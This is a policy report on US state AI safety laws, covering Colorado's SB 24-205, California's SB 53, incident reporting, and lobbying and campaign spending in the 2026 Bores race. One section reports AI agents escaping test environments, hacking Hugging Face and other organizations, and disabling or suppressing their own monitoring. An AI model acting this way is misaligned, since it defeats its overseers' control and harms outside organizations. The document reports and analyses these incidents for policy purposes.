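Colorado's law has come closest to testing the administration's case in court. SB 24-205 became law on May 17, 2024. Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, and Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also Democrats, sponsored it in the House. It applied to AI systems that helped make everyday decisions, such as who got a job, a loan, housing or medical care, and did not address catastrophic risk.

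Both the developers of these systems and the businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses would have had to assess their systems' effects, and developers would have had to give them documentation. The attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 per violation, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*

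Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but had doubts about it from the start. Legislators failed to agree on major changes in 2025, and that August they postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026. A working group that Polis had convened proposed a replacement in March 2026.

xAI sued on April 9, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It argued that the law would make it change its Grok chatbot to express the state's views, and that it reached development work entirely outside Colorado, where xAI had no offices. xAI also called important terms too vague and made the equal protection argument that the Justice Department relied on when it moved to join the case.

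On May 14, five weeks after xAI sued, Polis signed the weaker, notice-based replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reported. The original law never took effect, and no judge ruled on any of xAI's four arguments.

Seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the FTC (2026) still used Colorado's law as its main example of a state forcing companies to change AI output. But the case left no precedent that the administration can use against another state.

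Most of xAI's case, including the equal protection claim, would be harder to make against a frontier law. xAI cannot claim to have no ties to California, because its headquarters are in Palo Alto. The vagueness argument applies better, since developers might reasonably disagree about what it means for a model to "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Akerman still expects the argument to fail against SB 315, because courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil regulations than in criminal laws.

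### Where a first ruling might come from

A developer may want a frontier law challenged without being the company that sues. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's law, so suing over it would embarrass either company. xAI has been more willing to sue states. A trade association could also sue on its members' behalf, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did against the climate laws.

The Justice Department could also still challenge state AI laws. Its new Super Intelligence Task Force took over the earlier AI task force's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Akerman does not expect courts to seriously consider SB 315 until mid-to-late 2027, because the law's framework and audit duties start in 2028.

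An enforcement case could produce a ruling sooner. On November 15, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), links the suit to cybersecurity incidents. If Bonta relies on SB 53, OpenAI could challenge the law's constitutionality in its defense.

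## Whether the laws have changed what developers do

SB 53 has made developers send California information that no state had received before, but there is little public evidence that it has changed how they build or test models. California's was the only frontier law in force during 2026, so the evidence comes from one state over 11 months. The leading companies had already published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed. When AI agents at several companies broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, California said OpenAI had no duty to report the best-known case.

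### Frameworks before and after January 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025, all before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and real cases, reproduces a finding from the act in which the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislature added that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. SB 53 therefore doesn't explain why the leading companies have frameworks, but it could explain improvements to them or new frameworks at companies that had none.

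*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) provides a baseline for measuring improvement. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52 percent. Hardly any of the companies had specified how dangerous a model would have to become before they would pause development.

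The study points out that repeating the scoring would let outsiders see whether companies improve or backslide. Nobody appears to have published a repeat since SB 53 took effect, so any claim that the law has raised or lowered the quality of frameworks rests on impressions. A low score in a second round would not necessarily mean that a company had broken the law, because SB 53 makes a developer describe its approach to ten subjects but does not require most of the practices that the study rewards.

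Some changes clearly come from the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written to comply with SB 53 and kept its older voluntary policy alongside it. Large developers also now send summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether preparing them has led a company to find or fix anything.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes it harder to isolate the effect of California's law. Companies that sign the code must give the EU AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria. A signatory that improved its framework around the start of 2026 may have been responding to the code, California's law or both.

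California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI might therefore have a safety review even if SB 53 had never passed.

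### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards at that level to keep a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods.

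The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is," since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. By early December, it had not announced a finding on the complaint.

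This silence matters because the dispute was about what counts as failing to follow a framework. SB 53 penalizes large developers for such failures, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what qualifies as one remains legally unclear. Suppose a framework can reasonably be read in two ways, and only one would have required safeguards. If the developer may choose between them after the fact, it benefits from writing vaguely. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework, so the attorney general would have had grounds to argue for the stricter reading.

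Before 2026, the Midas Project could have made the same accusation using the same kinds of documents, but OpenAI would have risked only embarrassment. The law added the risk of a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It is unknown whether that risk made OpenAI or any other developer more careful with its next release.

### The hacking incidents and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. That same month, Anthropic said its Claude models had got out of test environments and into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta has also said its AI entered systems it should not have.

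These events were close to what supporters of frontier laws had warned about, and SB 53's reporting rule was in force. But Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold. The attack does not clearly fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the definitions concerning stolen weights and loss of control. The damage was far below the $1 billion needed to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized. The remaining kind is deception of the developer, and breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously deception.

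In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature described incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts," meaning a model's effects after release. The July attack was a different kind of event, since it happened while OpenAI was testing models, one of which it had not released.

| Event | Did SB 53 require a report? | How the public learned of it |
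|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | OpenAI's announcement on July 21 |
| Claude models enter three organizations | Probably not, with no reported deaths or injuries | Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI loses control of agents over 80 times in testing, as the state alleges | Only for cases involving injury or dangerous deception | The state's lawsuit in November |
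| OpenAI's internal agents prove able to disable monitoring | Possibly, as deception | OpenAI's report in October |

The last event is the most likely to have triggered the law. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The law would apply if an agent did this by deceiving the company, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk had increased that much. Any report it filed would be confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it decided the law applied.

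The office has not published the number of incident reports it has received. Its first anonymized summary is due in 2027, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the material shared with legislators and the governor may contain redactions. A count of zero could mean that no qualifying incident had occurred or that companies read the definitions narrowly.

Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. He has a good case on reporting. SB 1047 covered incidents in which no one was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January will not fill this gap, because both copied California's narrow definition. Their deadlines are shorter, but they apply only to incidents that meet that definition.

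The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* had praised SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The July attacks exposed a problem with using incident reports to identify those risks, because the reports are mostly required only after death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody can demonstrate a risk as well as one that causes injury, while there is still time to act.

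### What the attorneys general did instead

Companies voluntarily disclosed the summer's best-known incidents, but their disclosures were incomplete. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing." That was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure comes from a plaintiff, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. Even so, an official with investigative power learned more than companies had told the public.

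That power did not come from SB 53. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. States without frontier laws also acted. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced his own subpoena in August, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa's attorney general joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI.

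Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably endangers the community, and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unfair, unlawful, or fraudulent" business practices. News accounts mention no claim under SB 53, the frontier law, so the suit does not appear to be the first enforcement of that law.

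The older statutes fit Bonta's accusations better than SB 53 does. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper monitoring. SB 53 sets no standard for test environments, so this conduct would violate it only if OpenAI had promised something better in its framework. Bonta also alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements, but the state would have to connect these assurances to a catastrophic risk, meaning one of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A claim of ordinary business deception would not require that connection.

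The competition law's fines are up to $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, though a court can count many violations. Bonta is also asking that OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits it made from the allegedly risky ones. The "unlawful" part of the competition law lets the state rely on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still enter the case if evidence shows that OpenAI broke its framework.

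OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents. No court has tested either account yet.

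### Whistleblowers

No case of an employee using SB 53's whistleblower protections has become public. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, since a successful report might stay inside the company or the attorney general's office. Bonta accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. This would violate SB 53 if the company punished employees for making protected reports or used contracts to prevent such reports, but the statute is harder to apply to informal pressure.

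The most prominent warning of the year was made directly to the public. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could "kill all humans," and former colleagues quickly agreed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 does not protect public appeals, though a worried employee may want to make one if the danger they see breaks no law.

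### Changes after the attacks

OpenAI changed its practices more visibly after the Hugging Face attack than when SB 53 took effect. It promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more resources for stepping in when a model misbehaves. It also published technical and independent reports on the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would commit to third-party monitoring, which California does not require. The incident, the publicity and the threat of legal action explain these steps better than SB 53, a disclosure law that the state said did not cover the attack.

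OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. After the attack, OpenAI had admitted that it had not monitored its own agents in ways its researchers considered important. The amendment would have made the lesson from that failure a legal requirement for its competitors too.

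Newsom had ordered state agencies on September 18 to recommend changes to the law, including wider incident reporting that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents." The recommendations came two months later. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the governor's office, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, in place of standards the companies choose. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. The legislature would have to enact any of these changes.

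The working group behind SB 53 had expected disclosure to produce the evidence for later laws. California did move toward a stricter law, but most of the evidence came from outside the reporting system SB 53 created. The incidents cited for the new proposals came to light through company announcements, outside researchers and an investigation under older laws.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law as a first step that will inform later policies, but accepts that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. It treats several basic questions as still open in November 2026, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. One co-author has since joined the emergency services office, which will need expertise in such questions. Another, Mariano-Florentino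 Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, now works at Anthropic.

### Codifying old practice or preventing retreat

On one reading, SB 53 mostly turned existing practice into law. CSIS found that the states' most demanding bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 also sets no standards for what companies disclose. If the companies would have published the same documents anyway, the law has so far mainly added filings.

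On the other reading, this misses the purpose of SB 53, which Brookings called an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that outsiders can evaluate, monitor and enforce. If Anthropic was right that competition would tempt companies to cut back, the law could appear to have no effect for years and still matter when a company wants to skip a test it promised.

Under both readings, a careful company would behave much the same before and after the law, so its behavior can't show which reading is right. Less careful companies and those that cross the $500 million revenue threshold provide better evidence. Suppose a developer earns $400 million in 2025 and publishes no framework, then earns $600 million in 2026 and publishes one in January 2027, when the duty first applies to it. The law would be the most likely reason. If companies below the threshold routinely publish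 equally good frameworks, the law probably adds little. With so few frontier developers, one or two unusual companies could distort the comparison.

Revised frameworks would provide a second test, because SB 53 lets a company withdraw its promises. A researcher could count the specific, checkable commitments in each version, such as a named test with a numerical threshold. If the number fell, the law would have failed to stop companies from weakening their commitments, and the threat of penalties might even have encouraged them to be vague. If companies instead kept burdensome commitments while competitors not covered by the law dropped theirs, the case for SB 53 would be much stronger.

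Enforcement would also help answer the question. A ruling on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would clarify how binding companies' promises are, and Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, should reveal broken promises that outsiders cannot see. For now, the first reading fits the leading developers better, because they had frameworks before the law, California has announced no penalty under it, and the biggest changes in their conduct followed the July attacks.

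## Who shapes the bills: advocacy groups, company lobbying and campaign money

AI safety groups supplied much of the text that legislators started from when writing frontier-model bills. Technology companies won many of the later changes, usually by persuading a governor or a bill's author who needed votes. Opponents of the bills often complain that safety groups write them and legislators merely introduce them, while supporters often complain that companies use lobbying and donations to gut them. Both complaints are partly right. In 2026 the safety groups' and companies' camps also spent heavily on elections, most of all on the New York congressional race that Alex Bores lost.

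### Safety groups as drafters

In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had "drafted the bill in all but name." He attributed the center's views to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Part of the movement concentrates on preventing human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement, had given nearly $10 million to the center and $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. According to Fortune (2024), the investor Garry Tan wrote "EA just doing EA things" when he saw a list of SB 1047's supporters.

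Wiener's announcement on the California State Senate website named the center's lobbying arm as a sponsor. Nathan Calvin told Ball that the center set up that arm after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener."

Economic Security Project Action came up with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign for it. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that did not sponsor the bill, asked for mandatory outside audits, arguing in a letter that large companies "should not be grading their own homework." The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the letter in their analysis and agreed that audits might be critical.

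Ball had better evidence for his concern about conflicts of interest. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services if SB 1047 passed. After the press reported this, he announced that he would divest. Ball also warned that people who advise on a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. But experts also move to companies, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did when he joined Anthropic.

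Safety groups also helped in other states. Bores said in *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk at an event held by the research institute FAR.AI, that an earlier Illinois bill by Daniel Didech had nearly passed with "help from many people in this room."

The legislators also used their own judgment. Wiener accepted amendments that weakened SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) reported that he had his own reason for the bill, "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction." Bores showed his drafts to the companies that would have to comply.

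### What critics and companies changed

Industry influenced the RAISE Act before Bores introduced it. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he said in Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, adding that some of the criticism had been in good faith. His draft left out 1047's shutdown requirement, which had alarmed open-model developers, as well as its new state board and computing cluster. Even Ball offered constructive advice after Newsom's veto, suggesting that audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules be tried one at a time. A year later, SB 53 included whistleblower protections and transparency rules.

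| Bill | Who asked | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Economic Security Project Action | Public computing cluster | Kept, then carried into SB 53 |
| SB 1047 | Future of Life Institute | Mandatory outside audits | In the final text |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | No new regulator; no penalties before harm | Mostly granted |
| RAISE Act | Tech:NYC | Match California's law | Mostly granted |
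| SB 315 | TechNet | No audits without national standards | Refused, though audits start only in 2028 |
| SB 813 | Fathom | Independent verification organizations | Enacted as a voluntary system |

The best lobbying records come from the fight in New York. Transformer found in state disclosures that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services," which meant recruiting supporters through petitions, social media and community outreach. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads on the act appeared more than 6 million times. Transformer gave no comparable figure for the act's supporters, so it is unclear from these records which side spent more on lobbying.

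Some of the campaign material was misleading. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, said the act would bind developers who spent more than $5 million on computing for a frontier model or a model distilled from one. It left out the condition that a developer must also have spent more than $100 million in total, which excluded almost all developers.

Andrew Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his child-safety bill two years earlier. Bores accused opponents who had "lost the substantive debate" of trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money."

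It is harder to show that campaign money changed a bill's outcome. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly to please Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election. But the post offers no evidence that the donation affected the veto, and Newsom signed SB 53 the next year. Governor Hochul had donors on both sides of the RAISE Act.

Hochul's rewrite doesn't fit either complaint neatly. The industry group Tech:NYC got the law it had wanted, one modeled on California's SB 53, but Encode and two other safety advocacy groups had sponsored SB 53.

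### Why Leading the Future opposed Bores

Bores ran in 2026 for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress. The district is so heavily Democratic that the June 23 primary would in effect choose Nadler's successor. In November 2025, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, the group Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores.

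Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its affiliate Think Big spends on Democratic races, and another affiliate, American Mission, spends on Republican ones. A third affiliate is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics.

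The network copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the super PAC Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other candidates noticed. NOTUS reported that Josh Vlasto, who had advised Fairshake, now helps run Leading the Future. Bores was a suitable target for this strategy because he had written a prominent state AI law and was an underdog. The ads mostly avoided that law and attacked him for having worked at Palantir and for taking donations from its employees, although a Palantir co-founder was among the network's own donors.

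Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the donors wanted other politicians to believe that regulating AI would bring "complete political destruction." Leading the Future replied that it favored a national framework and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). Its support for Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants federal rules in place of state ones, is consistent with that reply.

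The group also said that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, but the reported spending contradicts this. By early March, Leading the Future's network had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and the main group on his side had spent about $600,000, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

### What each side spent

Bores's supporters eventually spent about two and a half times as much as Leading the Future did. The totals for Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC are as of December 1 and come from Transformer's tracker of federal filings, in *Think Big* (2026) and *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The other two totals are from late June and come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

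| Committee | Side | Main backers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | Leading the Future | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Public First, a network that Anthropic indirectly helps fund | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism | $2.5 million |

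Press reports give lower totals for his side because many appeared before the last filings. Transformer put Jobs and Democracy PAC's total at just over $13 million the day after the vote. Smaller groups also took part, including Guardrails Alliance, which reported $285,000 in the last week, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*.

Most of the money for Bores arrived late. By June 10, Think Big had reported spending $6.47 million in the race (FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026)), while Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported only $3.94 million (FEC (2026)). Nearly three quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's eventual total therefore came in the final two weeks, when many voters had probably made up their minds.

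OpenAI's president helped pay for the attacks on Bores, but OpenAI employees had given $57,500 directly to Bores's campaign by early June, according to an earlier copy of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Anthropic employees had given $186,000.

Voters would have struggled to trace the money on either side. Almost all of Think Big's funds came from Leading the Future, and almost all of Jobs and Democracy PAC's came from Public First organizations. Public First Action, the parent group of the Public First network, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Intercept later reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the report, including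 a watchdog's allegation that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Did the money decide the race?

Micah Lasher, a fellow State Assembly member, beat Bores by about 39 percent to 35, with most of the votes counted. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, so the result was hardly a vote against AI regulation. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" interested in the race that he would not take his cues from either.

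Lasher had strong advantages that had nothing to do with AI. He had worked for Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. All three endorsed him, as did many of the district's Democratic clubs, according to Nichols (2026) in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*. Bloomberg also put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Together, Bloomberg and Think Big spent about $18 million, close to the $21 million that the main outside groups spent supporting Bores.

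Betting odds and polls before the vote do not show that the attacks hurt Bores. When Leading the Future entered the race, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning and Lasher 61 percent. The day before the primary, they gave Bores 31 percent and Lasher 68 percent. Independent polling had Bores nine points behind in April. The May polls put the two within four points, and some had Bores ahead.

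Polls that the two networks commissioned are less useful because each result suited the group that paid for it. In March, Bores led Public First's poll with 20 percent, but in Leading the Future's poll he had 11 percent, behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, with 23 percent.

Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that "the backlash" brought him within a few thousand votes (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Encode had campaigned for the RAISE Act, so it had reason to describe the loss as a near miss. But the attacks brought Bores national coverage and much of the outside money on his side. If Leading the Future had ignored him, he might have lost by more, or he might have won if his supporters had spent the same money anyway. The four-point margin is small enough that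 either is possible, and one election is not enough evidence to tell which is right.

The campaign could still have deterred other legislators, as Bores predicted it would, according to Fortune (2026). Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, told NOTUS that his group wanted to reassure candidates that the "Death Star" would not destroy them for taking up AI policy. Illinois passed its audit law a month before the primary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, so its sponsors had less to fear. If the attacks frightened legislators elsewhere, the main effect would be bills that nobody introduced, which are hard to count.

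After the primary, the network kept most of its money out of close races. The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two leading AI networks, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million on hand. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

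### Wiener, Fiefia and the limits of three races

The authors of California's and Utah's frontier bills both won in 2026.

| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener | Doug Fiefia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office sought | US House, Manhattan | US House, San Francisco | Utah Senate |
| Frontier bill | RAISE Act, enacted in weaker form | SB 1047, vetoed; SB 53, enacted | HB 286, failed |
| Result | Lost the primary, about 35 to 39 percent | Won the general election | Won the primary, 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and then the seat |
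| Prominent opposition | Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg backed his rival | Nancy Pelosi backed his rival | The White House had opposed his bill |

Wiener beat San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan for the House seat Pelosi was leaving. He led 55 to 44 percent with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but when she endorsed Chan she stressed that she wanted more women in office. Wiener had the state Democratic Party's backing and had written more than 100 laws. Many supporters cited that record, which mostly concerns subjects such as housing and civil rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*.

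During his campaign, Wiener proposed taxing companies on the profits they gain by replacing workers with AI. His worst mistake was launching an AI chatbot that parodied Chan. Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned it, and he apologized and took it down. Some wealthy technology leaders supported him even though he had written a stricter bill than Bores's. As of late June, Leading the Future had opposed only Bores.

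Fiefia beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in the Republican primary on the same day that Bores lost, Broadband Breakfast reported. The White House had called Fiefia's bill "unfixable" four months earlier, so he was evidently able to defy a Republican president on AI and still win. But the margin alone is not enough to determine whether voters liked HB 286, preferred him for other reasons or had tired of McCay.

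These races show that writing a frontier bill does not always end a career, but not whether it usually helps or hurts. The three men ran in very different places against very different opponents, each had a reputation beyond AI, and nobody can know how they would have done without their bills. A fair test would compare many legislators who wrote such bills with similar legislators who wrote no AI bill, over several elections, but too few people have written one so far. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) similarly found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

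### What voters say about AI laws

Polls consistently find that most people want AI regulated, but support for a bill depends on who wrote the poll question and how it describes the bill. During the fight over SB 1047, opponents published a poll that described the bill in heavily negative terms. According to Astral Codex Ten, supporters then agreed on neutral wording with some of the bill's critics, and Californians favored the bill 62 to 25 percent. That is the most credible figure for any of these bills, because neither side wrote the question alone.

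The poll numbers need more caution. Transformer and Janssen both cite a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, but Transformer doesn't give the question's wording or the poll's sponsor. Two advocacy groups paid for the Utah poll on HB 286. Few people will object to safety plans in a poll that doesn't mention any drawbacks.

In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed the development of AI, NOTUS reported. This is good evidence of a general preference, but it does not show whether people want states or Congress to write the rules, or which rules they want.

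The polls also don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. In Manhattan, the two leading candidates had both supported the RAISE Act, so a voter who cared about it had little reason to choose one over the other. Most voters will never learn whether a state gives developers 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. Public support can help a legislator pass some kind of AI law, but it puts little pressure on anyone over those details, so safety groups, companies and governors are left to bargain over them.
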